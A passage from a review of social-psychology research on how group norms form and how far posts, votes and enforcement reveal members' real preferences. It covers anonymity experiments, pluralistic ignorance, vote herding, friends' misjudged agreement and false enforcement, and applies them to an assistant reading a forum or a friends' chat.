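These ideas come from work on small groups in general. Prentice, Miller and Lightdale distinguished bond-based from identity-based groups but did not spell out what the distinction meant for influence. Postmes and Spears proposed that personal influence would dominate in bond-based groups and shared identity in identity-based ones.

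### Norms deduced from an identity and norms built up by members

Postmes and colleagues later gave group identity a larger role in bond-based groups. In their 2005 paper, they argue that friends also form a sense of what "we" think, but in a different way. Members deduce a norm when they start from something they know about the group as a whole and apply it to themselves. They induce a norm when they start from what individuals contribute and come to see it as the group's.

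Some of the astronomy forum's norms follow from its topic, so a newcomer can deduce that horoscopes are unwelcome before reading any threads. Members also post their worst photographs every April, and if that custom began as one person's joke that others copied, a newcomer couldn't deduce it from the topic. Most norms among the seven friends probably formed in this way, from something one friend did and the others copied.

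The idea owes something to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that solidarity could come from people's differences as well as their similarities. In a village where each person has a different trade, for example, the differences help hold the village together. *The induction of shared identity* offers some support for this in present-day groups. It reports three studies in which building an identity from the bottom up was associated with a stronger feeling of being distinctive as an individual. People who felt more distinctive tended to see the group more as a unit, and those who saw it that way identified with it more. The studies are about how identity forms, so they are only indirect evidence about norms.

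Postmes and colleagues expect nearly every real group to have norms of both origins, so knowing which kind a group is does not settle where a particular norm came from. They also cite an earlier experiment in which anonymous strangers, who did not expect to deal with each other again, developed a norm during a single discussion. Personal ties may help people form norms, but such ties are evidently not necessary.

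### What anonymity does to a norm

If members follow a norm because they see each other as interchangeable, hiding what makes them individuals should strengthen the norm. This is the main idea of the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). It contradicts an older view that people who lose their individuality in a crowd also lose their self-control.

Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, recount the experiments that undermined the older view. In 1969, Zimbardo found that female students in oversized hoods and coats gave an experimenter's accomplice longer electric shocks than students in their own clothes and name tags did. But soldiers gave longer shocks when they were identifiable. Ten years later, Johnson and Downing dressed some participants as nurses and others in Ku Klux Klan robes, and the nurses gave fewer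 shocks. Anonymity seemed to make people behave as the situation suggested they should, whether cruelly or kindly.

According to the SIDE model, anonymity strengthens whichever identity is most prominent in a person's mind. Spears, Lea and Lee reported an early test of this in 1990, with groups that talked by computer. Anonymous groups moved furthest towards the norm when the instructions stressed the group, and moved away from it when the instructions stressed individual differences.

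Later results are in the same direction on average, but the effect is small. Huang and Li combined 13 journal articles and found an overall effect size of 0.16. It was 0.33 when members could not see one another, but sitting in separate rooms or withholding personal details had no clear effect. The effect was also larger when participants knew of an outgroup (0.22) than when they did not (0.10), as self-categorization theorists would expect. They included only peer-reviewed articles, so the true figures could be lower if experiments that found nothing were harder to publish.

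The effect of anonymity on norms also depends on the type of identity. In the experiment on British food and televised sport, some groups talked over a live webcam and others without seeing each other. Anonymity strengthened the national norms, but seeing one another strengthened the gender norms, presumably because the webcam showed who was a man and who was a woman. *Verbal Venting in the Social Web*, a laboratory study of blog comments, found that people wrote more aggressively when earlier comments were aggressive. Anonymity had no direct effect on aggression, and anonymous participants showed only a tendency to follow the aggressive norm more closely.

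Anonymity also protects people from punishment, so a member who cares little for the group may say what she really thinks. Anonymous answers may therefore reflect the group's influence heavily, slightly or not at all, which matters for how a system questions members.

### Strangers with and without photographs

Most of this research gave participants a shared identity. Postmes and Spears expected anonymity to have the opposite effect in bond-based groups, where influence should depend on knowing who is speaking. They reported an experiment on this in 2000. The 2005 paper evidently reports the same experiment with fuller statistics, since the design, topics and figures match. The two reports therefore count as one piece of evidence.

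The participants were University of Amsterdam students who did not know each other, in groups of three. Software failures reduced the number of groups from 32 to 30. A computer told the students about both kinds of group and then gave them a test that supposedly matched them with suitable people, though it actually assigned everyone at random. Some picked adjectives to describe themselves and their two best friends, and were told that their group consisted of people who could well have been their close friends. Others answered 43 questions about political and social values, and were told that their group shared their outlook.

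Each group then discussed two issues by text for 15 minutes each: the spread of temporary employment contracts and a plan to build an airport on an artificial island. In a pilot study, students had mostly opposed both and expected other students to oppose them too. Half the groups saw photographs of their members on the screen, and half saw only user codes. Afterwards the students privately rated their own attitudes on a nine-point scale, with higher scores meaning views closer to the student norm.

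Anonymity went with more polarised attitudes in the identity groups (an average of 6.93 without photographs and 5.88 with them) but less polarised attitudes in the bond groups (5.76 without and 7.17 with). This reversal was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004). The difference within bond groups was also significant (*p* = 0.02), but the one within identity groups was just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), and Postmes and Spears call it a trend.

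The experiment had only seven or eight groups in each condition, and all the participants were students. The bond groups were not groups of friends. Their members rated their attraction to each other at 4.75 on a scale whose midpoint is 5, compared with 3.82 in the identity groups. That is much weaker than the attachment among people who have known each other for years. The experiment didn't measure attitudes before the discussion, so it shows differences between conditions but not how much anyone's attitude changed.

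The study also gives little support to the idea that liking produces the influence. Groups whose members liked each other more did not polarise significantly more (the correlation was 0.19). With 30 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the result does not establish one.

The computer told participants outright what kind of group they were in, so they might have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. Postmes and Spears give two reasons to doubt this. Participants were equally visible to the experimenter in every condition, so any pressure to please should have been the same with and without photographs. Participants trying to please would also have had to guess that photographs should have opposite effects in the two kinds of group, which is unlikely.

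These replies work well against deliberate compliance, but less well against the possibility that some labels suited what people saw on the screen better than others. People have clear expectations of both kinds of group. When Postmes and colleagues asked 45 students at an English university to describe them, the students called groups built on relationships loving and friendly, and groups built on shared ideals goal-directed and formal. Someone who expects near-friends and sees only a code may find the conversation awkward, as may someone who expects political allies and sees three photographs. This fits the students' own reports that photographs made it easier to form an impression of the others in bond groups but harder in identity groups. Awkward conversations might persuade people less, whatever the source of influence.

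### A second experiment, without the labels

Postmes and colleagues addressed the worry about labels in a second experiment, with 24 more groups of three Amsterdam students. This time the groups did activities together. Members of bond groups threw a ball while calling out each other's names, let themselves fall and be caught, and made a poster with a picture of each member. Members of identity groups took turns speaking on a political issue and then made a poster of the group's view.

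The researchers chose a proposed extra tax on graduates as the issue because students misjudged each other's views on it. In a pilot study with 48 people, average support for the tax was 2.06 on a nine-point scale, but participants estimated other students' support at 6.15. The students showed pluralistic ignorance, as the Oregon landlords did, and speaking in turn would have let the members discover that they agreed.

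The groups then discussed by text whether governments or others should regulate information on the internet. Some members saw photographs and first names, and others saw only codes. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinion beforehand, and opposition to regulation averaged 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

| After discussion | Bond groups, identifiable | Bond groups, anonymous | Identity groups, identifiable | Identity groups, anonymous |
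|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own attitude | 4.93 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 5.02 |
| What members thought the others' attitude was | 5.13 | 4.49 | 4.61 | 5.36 |

The reversal appeared again, and this time the earlier measurement showed that attitudes had shifted. But the difference in members' own attitudes was now significant in identity groups (*p* = 0.05) and not in bond groups (*p* = 0.13). Postmes and colleagues attribute this to the small number of groups, and when they pooled both experiments, each effect was clear and about the same size. Their explanation is reasonable, but the pooled result rests on 54 groups of students from one university, tested by overlapping research teams. Huang and Li mention the 2005 paper as a complication for the SIDE model, but they did not compare the two kinds of group in their own analysis. A replication with real friends, by other researchers, would be much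 stronger evidence.

The transcripts best show how the norms formed. Identity groups wrote less than bond groups, about 463 words compared with 615, and returned to regulation and freedom about twice as often. Bond groups drifted into other topics and personal experience. Members of the anonymous identity groups expressed fairly polarised views from the start and changed little afterwards, as expected if they had deduced the norm in advance. In the identifiable bond groups, views became steadily more extreme during the discussion. If this holds outside the laboratory, an assistant could learn a forum's norm from the first few replies to a question, but in a chat among friends it would have to wait until the conversation ended.

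In every condition in the table, members thought the others opposed regulation more than the members themselves did on average, a pattern the researchers did not test. If everyone had judged the others correctly, the two averages would have been about the same. The gaps were 0.20 and 0.21 points in the bond groups and 0.42 and 0.34 in the identity groups. With so few groups, this may be chance, but we would expect it if people who think of a group through its prototype picture the other members as more extreme than they are.

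## Do public posts and votes show what members want?

Posts and votes are fair evidence of a group's norms but weak evidence of what its members privately want. In identity-based groups, the most visible members are often unlike the rest. In bond-based groups, everyone may be visible, but friends keep some disagreements to themselves and don't notice others.

### Conformity as evidence of a norm

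If members of a group could say something in several ways but nearly all choose the same one, they probably share a norm, even if nobody has ever stated it. Sassenberg used this idea in a second study of chat channels, which covered 15 channels and 220 hours. He looked at interchangeable expressions, which a user could swap without changing the message, as one might swap "hi" and "hello". His diversity index was

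*D* = 1 − ∑ *p<sub>k</sub>*²,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of uses that go to expression *k*. It equals the chance that two uses picked at random are different. If 80 per cent of a channel's greetings are "hi" and two other greetings have 10 per cent each, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. If everyone writes "hi", it is 0.

On-topic channels, which are identity-based, scored 0.48 and off-topic channels 0.54, so the on-topic channels were slightly more uniform, as the theory predicts. The difference is tiny. A channel that split 60 to 40 between two greetings would score 0.48, and one that split 60, 30 and 10 between three would score 0.54. With only 15 channels, a few unusual channels could produce a gap of that size. Even a large gap would show only that members of on-topic channels follow norms more closely, not that they like the norms.

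### When members misjudge one another

Pluralistic ignorance can make a whole group's public behaviour misleading. The best-known evidence comes from Prentice and Miller's 1993 study of attitudes to drinking at Princeton. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were.

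Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, put the same questions to new students at Princeton. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76. In a 1986 survey they describe, Perkins and Berkowitz asked students to choose among five statements about drinking. Fewer than 20 per cent chose one of the two more permissive statements as their own view, but over 60 per cent chose one of those two as the general campus attitude. An observer who judged the campus by its parties would probably also have thought students were more permissive than they were.

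Embarrassment might explain part of the gap, since these studies compare what people report about themselves with what they guess about others. In Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a 2025 survey, students rated their own use of pornography at 3.53 on an eight-point scale and estimated the norm at 4.65. Some of them may have understated their own use.

Schroeder and Prentice also ran an experiment on whether these beliefs affect behaviour. Some first-year students discussed how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported 3.10 drinks a week and the second reported 5.05. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and it rests on self-reports from 143 of the original 452 students. Yet the gap between students' own comfort and their estimate of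 others' comfort shrank by about the same amount in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice think that learning about the misjudgment weakened the pressure to follow the norm, rather than changing students' view of what the norm was.

Later work has found similar errors about how much students drink, which is a descriptive norm. *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (Estep, 2005) describes research by Wesley Perkins and Michael Haines on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges. In some cases, over 70 per cent overestimated their peers' drinking. However, Rutgers' *Individual Attitudes Toward Heavy Alcohol Use Is a Key Predictor* describes a study in which students' own attitudes may have predicted heavy drinking better than peer pressure did. Both findings can be true, because behaviour can show which students like drinking most and still exaggerate how much students in general like it.

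Votes can misrepresent what members want in the same way. In research published in 1931, Daniel Katz found that most white fraternity members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out. According to Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), these members wrongly believed they were in the minority. Fraternities are a standard example of a bond-based group, so personal ties evidently do not prevent this kind of mistake.

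### Who posts and who only reads

In a large group, nobody can observe everyone, so members judge the group by the people they see. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* argues that the most visible members tend to be those who hold the group's distinctive values most strongly. In a 1972 study at Vassar, a college with a liberal ethos, students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Korte, who ran the study, blamed a vocal minority of the most liberal students and staff. Prison guards and inmates have also overestimated their own side's support for a hard line, partly because hardliners acted as spokesmen.

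These visible members resemble the group's prototype. They may well be sincere, but their public statements are a poor guide to what they or anyone else would choose in private.

A few members may also write most of what the others read. The same review cites evidence that a politically extreme minority creates most of the political content people see on social media. Suppose 400 of the astronomy forum's 40,000 members write 90 per cent of its posts, and 75 per cent of those 400 want automatic AI summaries (option X), compared with 30 per cent of the other members. If all members post in line with their own views, about 70 per cent of the posts on the question will favour X, although only about 30 per cent of members do.

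People who love or hate AI tools are probably more likely than other members to join a thread about them. Without information about the silent members, an assistant cannot tell whether the thread overstates support or opposition. Unequal participation would do little harm if the people who post were a fair sample of the community, since a random sample of 400 members would usually estimate support to within five percentage points.

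Voting takes less effort than posting, but most views of a comment still don't lead to a vote. On one social news site, users viewed 101,281 comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, or about three votes for every 100 views (UPI, 2013). The share of readers who vote may be higher than 3 per cent, since one reader can view hundreds of comments and rate only a few. A reader who doesn't vote on a comment may agree with it, dislike it or not care, and the vote count doesn't show which. Silence is even harder to interpret where members fear punishment for dissent.

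### Early votes sway later ones

The figures come from an experiment in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up vote and others a down vote, then compared them with comments they had left alone. Because the votes were random, any later difference between the groups could not be due to quality.

According to MIT News, an artificial up vote on a comment made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote it up. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would otherwise have voted it up, 66 would after the artificial vote. These comments ended with average ratings 25 per cent higher than the untouched ones. Artificial down votes attracted some further down votes, but they had no such lasting effect because even more users corrected them.

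One early vote probably mattered so much because the site's comments received only about three ratings each on average. A comment's score may therefore depend a good deal on who happened to see it first. Muchnik and colleagues thought the extra up votes came partly from changed opinions and partly from higher turnout. If the early vote changed people's opinions, later votes may accurately reflect preferences that the voting itself produced. If it mainly drew in people who already liked the comment, the score is more a measure of who bothered to vote.

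The effect also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in IT, economics, general news or "fun". Votes on a question about telescope mounts might therefore be little affected, while a vote on AI summaries could easily become political. Duncan Watts, then at Microsoft Research, asked whether the bias towards up votes was peculiar to this site. The experiment tested ratings of comments rather than votes on a group's policy, so an assistant could not use its results to correct scores elsewhere. They are still a reason to distrust small differences in score, including when developers use votes to train an AI model.

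Votes can also reflect personal ties. The herding depended partly on whether users were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. In a mixed group, an up vote may mean "I agree", "this belongs here" or "I like you", and the total counts all three the same way.

### What friends leave unsaid

The seven friends can all see each other, so an unrepresentative sample is not their main problem. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* attributes errors in small groups to misleading behaviour instead. For example, a student who is confused in a lecture may keep quiet for fear of looking stupid. When nobody else raises a hand, she concludes that the others understand, without considering that they may be afraid too.

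People also overestimate how clearly their feelings show. This is most likely to matter when they want to complain without causing offence. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clear their negative feedback is, but not their positive feedback. If one of the seven friends asks, "The usual place again, then?" and expects everyone to notice her reluctance, the others may hear only a plan for Friday. Friends may be especially likely to hint like this because they have a relationship to protect, but this is an inference, since much of the research concerns strangers, classmates and colleagues.

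An assistant that reads the chat is in no better position than the friends, since nothing in the messages distinguishes contentment from politeness.

### How well do friends know each other's views?

Friends might make up for this with what they know about each other. *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks* (Goel, Mason and Watts, 2010) tested that knowledge with a Facebook survey that asked people yes-or-no questions about their own views and their friends' views. The 47 political questions produced 12,163 cases in which both friends had answered and one had guessed the other's answer. Friends agreed 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for random pairs, but they thought they agreed 80 per cent of the time.

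Some of that agreement is automatic when nearly everyone holds the same view. Goel and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate the results for questions that divide people evenly. They defined weak ties as friends who had no mutual friends and did not discuss politics, and strong ties as friends who had 20 mutual friends and did discuss politics.

| On an evenly divided question | Weak ties | Typical friends | Strong ties |
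|---|---|---|---|
| Friends agree | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| People think their friend agrees | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| People guess their friend's answer correctly | 68% | 74% | 79% |

The gap between perceived and actual agreement falls from 13 points to 7 as friends become closer. People also guess their close friends' views more accurately, but mostly because close friends agree more. Someone who always guessed that a friend agreed with them would be right 62, 67 and 73 per cent of the time as closeness increased. People's actual guesses are right only 6 or 7 points more often than that, for both strong and weak ties.

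Personal knowledge would be most useful when friends disagree, but people noticed only 41 per cent of disagreements with typical friends and 46 per cent of those with close friends with whom they discussed politics. Participants could skip a question if they did not know a friend well enough to guess, so these figures may overstate how often people notice disagreement.

Tact cannot be the whole explanation. People also noticed disagreement 41 per cent of the time on the survey's frivolous questions, such as whether a friend would rather fly or read minds, and few friends would hide their views on these to keep the peace. Goel and colleagues conclude that people partly project their own opinions onto their friends and partly rely on stereotypes of the kind of people their friends are. People with minority views correctly expected less agreement than people with majority views, but they still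 expected too much.

These errors could badly mislead a small group. Suppose four of the seven friends want AI summaries only on request (Y), three want none at all (Z), and each guesses as accurately as the typical friend in the survey. Someone who wants Y has three friends who agree with her and three who do not. She will recognise agreement 90 per cent of the time and mistake disagreement for agreement 59 per cent of the time, so she will expect about 4.5 of the other six to agree with her (0.90 × 3 + 0.59 × 3). Someone who wants Z will expect about 4.2 (0.90 × 2 + 0.59 × 4). Counting themselves, people on both sides will think their side has at least five of the seven.

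The Princeton students' mistake looks like the opposite one, because they thought their friends differed from them, but the two errors can occur together. People who like drinking more may expect others to like it more, even while nearly everyone overestimates how much others like it. Averaging people's estimates can cancel out errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If the seven friends each estimated the support for Y, their estimates would average 3.9, close to the true figure of 4. But if all seven secretly dislike the bar and think the others like it, the average will repeat their mistake.

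Goel and colleagues did not compare bond-based with identity-based groups. Their participants were mostly liberal American Facebook users, and the friends answered as pairs rather than as members of a group. Friends who have eaten together for years may know one another's tastes in food better than their views on taxes. Still, the results are good evidence against assuming that friends can speak for one another, especially on a question they have never discussed.

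### Shared communities and personal ties

People can know things about each other because they belong to the same community or because they have dealt with each other personally. The linguist Herbert Clark called the first kind of shared knowledge communal common ground and the second personal common ground. Two cyclists who have never met can each assume that the other knows what a derailleur is, while a private joke depends on a shared history.

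In *Finding Common Ground*, Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of shared communities from those of network closeness on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They used starter packs, which are user-made lists of 8 to 150 accounts, often based on a profession, place or interest. Nobody posts to a starter pack, so its members can't pick up a writing style from it. For 191,648 pairs of users, they counted the packs that both belonged to and measured how similar their vocabulary was, giving more weight to words that few other users wrote.

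Pairs of users who shared one pack had vocabularies about twice as similar as those of comparable pairs who shared none (0.104 against 0.053, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of words). Similarity kept rising with more packs, but more slowly, and packs on different topics added more than several on the same topic. Users who followed each other directly or were connected through only a few others also had more similar vocabularies. Shared communities added about another 0.027, however far apart users were in the network.

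So a similar vocabulary does not show that two people are friends, and a map of who follows whom misses part of what people have in common. An assistant needs data on both memberships and ties to distinguish shared identity from personal ties. But the study does not show that belonging to a community causes people to write alike. A user who makes a list of cyclists may choose people because they already post about cycling, in which case they wrote alike before they were listed together. Following someone is also a much weaker tie than friendship.

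The study is even less informative about preferences, which Kumar and colleagues did not try to measure. Forum members who like AI summaries and members who dislike them will both write "summary", "thread" and "opt out", and a long argument could make their vocabularies more alike. The study also dropped pairs in which either user had fewer than 50 usable words, so people who rarely post are missing here as well.

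### Which meanings of preference can public behaviour support?

No study has tested posts and votes against all five meanings of a group's preference, so the table is an inference from the evidence on conformity, visibility, voting and friendship.

| Meaning | Identity-based group | Bond-based group |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of private preferences | Weak support, because keen members post more and early votes sway later ones | Weak support, because friends soften or hide disagreement |
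| Prototype | Fair support, since visible members often express what sets the group apart | Little support, since members think of particular people |
| Accepted practice | Good support, if the record shows what members repeat and let stand | Good support, though nobody may like the practice |
| Enforced rule | Some support, if removals and warnings are visible | Weak support, since a cold silence leaves little record |
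| Joint decision | Weak support, unless members accepted the voting procedure beforehand | Good support, if everyone has openly agreed |

The bottom right-hand cell is consistent with the evidence that friends hide their views, because a joint commitment, as Gilbert describes it, depends on what people openly express. If all seven friends write "fine, no summaries", they have made a decision and an assistant can hold them to Z, but it should not report that all seven prefer Z.

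A post in favour of X with 900 up votes and few down votes shows that the forum tolerates the idea and that several hundred people were willing to endorse it at the time. The other 39,000 members have neither agreed to X nor said they want it.

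## Who enforces a group's norms, and do members support them?

Enforcement is good evidence of which norms carry a penalty, but weak evidence of how many members support them, even though punishing someone usually takes more trouble than voting. People sometimes punish others for breaking norms they themselves privately reject. On forums, a few moderators also do most of the formal enforcement, and their decisions can differ a good deal from what members would have decided.

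### Are members harsher on insiders?

In 1988, José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked students in Belgium to judge either a Belgian or a North African student. Participants rated a likeable Belgian above a similar North African, but an unlikeable Belgian below a similar North African. Psychologists call this harsher judgment of an unlikeable member of one's own group the black sheep effect. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) argues that the harsher judgment protects members' view of the group, because someone they don't consider a proper member does not count against it.

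Coull and colleagues looked for signs of this effort in an experiment with 63 psychology students. The students read about three good psychologists and one who interrupted his patients and mixed up their records, while a recording of facts about Andorra played. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad one more harshly than the other students did. Their performance on the Andorra facts suggested that he also took up more of their attention.

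They also cite research in which people who identified strongly with a group considered such people less typical of it. This could distort what members say the group wants. If the astronomy forum's regulars no longer see a dissenter as a real amateur astronomer, they may leave her out when they describe what "we" think. This is an inference, since the research measured how people judged individuals rather than how they described a group's preference.

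Breaking a norm seems to affect how people judge members of their own group more than being unpleasant does. Bettencourt et al. (2015) combined 536 comparisons from 136 studies conducted up to 2009. When someone did something bad that also broke the group's norms, people judged insiders 0.61 standard deviations more harshly than outsiders. The gap was 0.72 when the behaviour broke a norm but was otherwise neutral. When the behaviour was neutral and within the norms, people favoured insiders by 0.20.

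But many of those studies were small, and larger ones have not found the effect. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reported six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. For example, Americans read about a brawl started by either American or foreign basketball fans, and French students judged a homophobic person who was either young or middle-aged. The average difference between insiders and outsiders was −0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06. That interval is probably too narrow, because several of the experiments took more than one measurement from each person, but an interval twice as wide would still exclude anything close to 0.61.

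The experiments used very broad groups, whose norms against brawling or homophobia do little to distinguish one group from another. Coull and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the black sheep effect appeared only for qualities that helped define the group. If that is right, the astronomy forum might be harsher on a regular who posts horoscopes than on a visiting astrologer, but no harsher on a rude regular than on a rude visitor.

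Members may punish insiders for reasons other than identification with the group. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, found that people judged insiders who broke pandemic norms more harshly than insiders who followed them. Beliefs about what people ought to do explained a modest part of this difference, and social identity explained none. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023), in *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, attribute harshness towards insiders to worry about the group's cohesion. When the deviant is a whole group within a larger category, its members may instead protect it, which Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective deviance*, call the "Deviant Ingroup Protection effect". A faction of the forum might therefore defend a practice that the rest of the forum condemns.

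The black sheep effect is probably smaller and more dependent on circumstances than the early studies suggested. When it occurs, it shows that the people reacting care about the norm, but it doesn't show how many others agree with them.

### Committed members who dissent

Dominic Packer's normative conflict model distinguishes two reasons members don't conform to a group's norms. Some dissent, challenging a norm because they want to change it, while others disengage, distancing themselves from the group. The model predicts that committed members will dissent when they think a norm harms the group.

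In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested this in four studies. When people recalled past disagreements in their groups, those who identified strongly with the group said they had spoken up for its sake. In two experiments, strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. So a devoted member of the astronomy forum might put up with a rule that takes her an hour a week to follow, yet object to one that drives beginners away.

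Other members may not see this as loyalty. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) compared 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 American presidential election with 340 who supported Donald Trump. The Trump supporters considered the Harris supporters less loyal and less typical of Republicans than the Harris supporters considered themselves. People tend to describe their own motives favourably, so this difference does not establish who was right, but it is a reason for an assistant not to rely on the majority's account of what dissenters want.

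An earlier paper by Packer, listed by the Group Processes Lab, reports that weakly identified members stay silent about a group's problems while strongly identified members speak up. Many members may therefore dislike a rule that few openly criticize, because they don't care enough to argue. Giving more weight to committed members would not settle which side speaks for the group, since commitment can lead people either to enforce a norm or to attack it.

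### Do friends punish each other or let things pass?

Two accounts of enforcement in close-knit groups make opposite predictions. Suppose one of the seven friends keeps showing screenshots of the chat to outsiders. Whoever tells him to stop risks a quarrel, while all the others benefit if he stops, so each of them would prefer someone else to speak up.

The sociologist Christine Horne argued in 2001 that personal ties help solve this problem through metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. The friends who stay out of the quarrel can reward the one who speaks up with their approval. People who depend on each other care more about staying on good terms, so they have more reason to give this approval and to seek it. Stronger ties should therefore lead to more enforcement.

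Experiments reported in Horne's *Explaining Norm Enforcement* support part of this account. Concern for relationships explained why people backed those who punished, but the direct gains and losses from the punishment did not. The experiments measured actual behaviour, but the participants depended on each other without necessarily being friends.

Andreas Flache and Michael Macy reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, using computer simulations. Their simulated members could give each other approval in return for meeting the group's obligations, or just in return for approval. They learned by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that had been rewarded. An exchange between two people is much easier to discover this way than one that involves everybody. If seven members each cooperated at random half the time, any given pair would both cooperate in one round in four, but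 all seven would cooperate in only one round in 128.

Pairs therefore settle into approving of each other, whether or not they meet the group's obligations. Withdrawing approval from a friend who breaks a norm would then put the friendship at risk, so the members stay on good terms and the norm goes unenforced. Later work with game theory suggests that rational members could also reach this outcome if they were uncertain about the shared task, so the result does not depend on simple trial-and-error learning.

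In both accounts, friends want each other's approval, but the accounts differ on what earns it. The table lists observations that could help decide between them. The predictions are inferences from the two mechanisms.

| Observation | If Horne is right | If Flache and Macy are right |
|---|---|---|
| How the others treat someone who rebukes a friend | They approve of her more | They approve of her no more than before |
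| How compliance changes as ties grow stronger | It rises | It falls, though members are on better terms |
| What happens when members cannot reward each other individually | Enforcement falls, because nobody can reward the enforcer | Compliance rises, because pairs cannot trade approval |

The third test would be the most informative because an experimenter could randomly choose which groups allow individual rewards and which prevent them. Observing existing groups would be less conclusive, since close friends may break fewer norms to begin with or may have chosen each other because they agree.

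Research on real relationships mostly concerns wrongs against other people rather than breaches of a group's own norms. In more than 25 experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, people consistently chose to protect loved ones at society's expense. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five experiments with 2,170 people. Participants wanted less punishment by authorities for someone close to them than for someone distant, but they punished the close person more themselves and were more likely to confront that person directly.

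*When the Ones We Love Misbehave* seems to contradict the last point. Across four studies, which included daily reports of real events, people were less inclined to punish or criticise those close to them. Perhaps people feel more forgiving towards a friend but also more responsible for saying something. Asking people what they would do may not settle the question. Warren, discussing an earlier study for the British Psychological Society, notes that its participants only predicted their own behaviour and may have underestimated how far they would go to protect someone they loved.

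Horne's account and Flache and Macy's may describe different ties. Washington State University's *Confronting bad behavior* illustrates Horne's theory with a person at a playground who is more likely to confront bad behaviour when she is with like-minded friends. Her ties are to the onlookers, and the offender appears to be a stranger. In the chat, the onlookers are also the offender's friends, which gives them a reason not to intervene. Horne's mechanism seems most likely to prevail when a breach hurts several of the friends, and Flache and Macy's when it hurts nobody in particular.

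An assistant that reads the group chat should therefore not assume that the friends approve of something because no one rebukes it there. They may be overlooking it, or one of them may have raised it in person.

### Enforcing a norm one does not hold

Pluralistic ignorance can explain why people obey a norm that few of them like, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) proposed in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people do this to look sincere. Someone who conforms only to fit in may worry that others can tell, and criticising people who break the norm makes her own support for it look genuine.

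In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine and graded them over a computer network. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and C contained vinegar. Each student first saw the grades of four other tasters, whom the computer simulated. All four gave A high grades, and on average they rated B below C. After the student answered, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four and gave A and B the same high grade. The students then graded everyone's tasting skill, either publicly or anonymously.

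Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 followed the majority and rated B below A. These students gave the dissenter lower marks than they gave the four tasters in the majority when their judgments of the tasters were public, but higher marks when their judgments were anonymous. Students who had not followed the majority favoured the dissenter in both conditions. Since the researchers randomly assigned students to judge publicly or anonymously, the reversal is good evidence that an audience changed how conformists treated the dissenter.

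Some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred A rather than hidden their real opinion. Eleven students rated B above A, against the majority, so people evidently perceived differences between identical wines.

The second experiment had a better check on private opinion. The researchers gave 76 students a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal and attributed it to a prize-winning Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A is 4 and a C is 2. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated students had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the text rated the lone critic lower than the others in public. In private, they rated the critic and the others about equally, so this time they showed no hidden preference for the critic.

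Willer and colleagues then tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. They told 45 students about someone who had praised the same text in a group discussion, and asked them to guess that person's private opinion of the text on a ten-point scale. The average guess was 7.73 if the person had also given a critic of the text a low mark for competence, and 6.31 if not. Observers who treat enforcement as a sign of conviction make the same inference, and may be wrong for the same reason.

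Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, however, argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to the possibility that an enforcer is hiding something, and that their suspicion depends on the context. False enforcement also has limits. In a pilot study for the wine experiment, the students did not go along with the simulated tasters who praised the vinegary wine. In the main experiments, the only punishment was a low mark, which participants could give without losing anything. The norms were shared judgments about wine and prose rather than rules of conduct, and the participants were strangers. Willer and colleagues think the effect might be stronger in groups whose approval people depend on, but they did not test this.

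Enforcement could be a misleading guide to how many members support a rule. Suppose 200 of a forum's 1,000 active members support a rule, and half of them rebuke people who break it. The other 800 privately oppose it, but 15 per cent of them also rebuke people, to avoid suspicion. Of the 220 enforcers, 120 oppose the rule. A rebuke is still some evidence that the person giving it supports the rule, because supporters are more than three times as likely as opponents to enforce it. But most enforcers are opponents because opponents outnumber supporters four to one.

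People may also enforce a norm they do not follow. Horne's *Norm Enforcement in Heterogeneous Groups* reports experiments on mixed groups in which, under some conditions, isolated minorities enforced the majority's norms without obeying them, while majorities obeyed their own norms without enforcing them. Under those conditions, an observer who assumed that the enforcers were the norm's supporters would have identified the wrong people.

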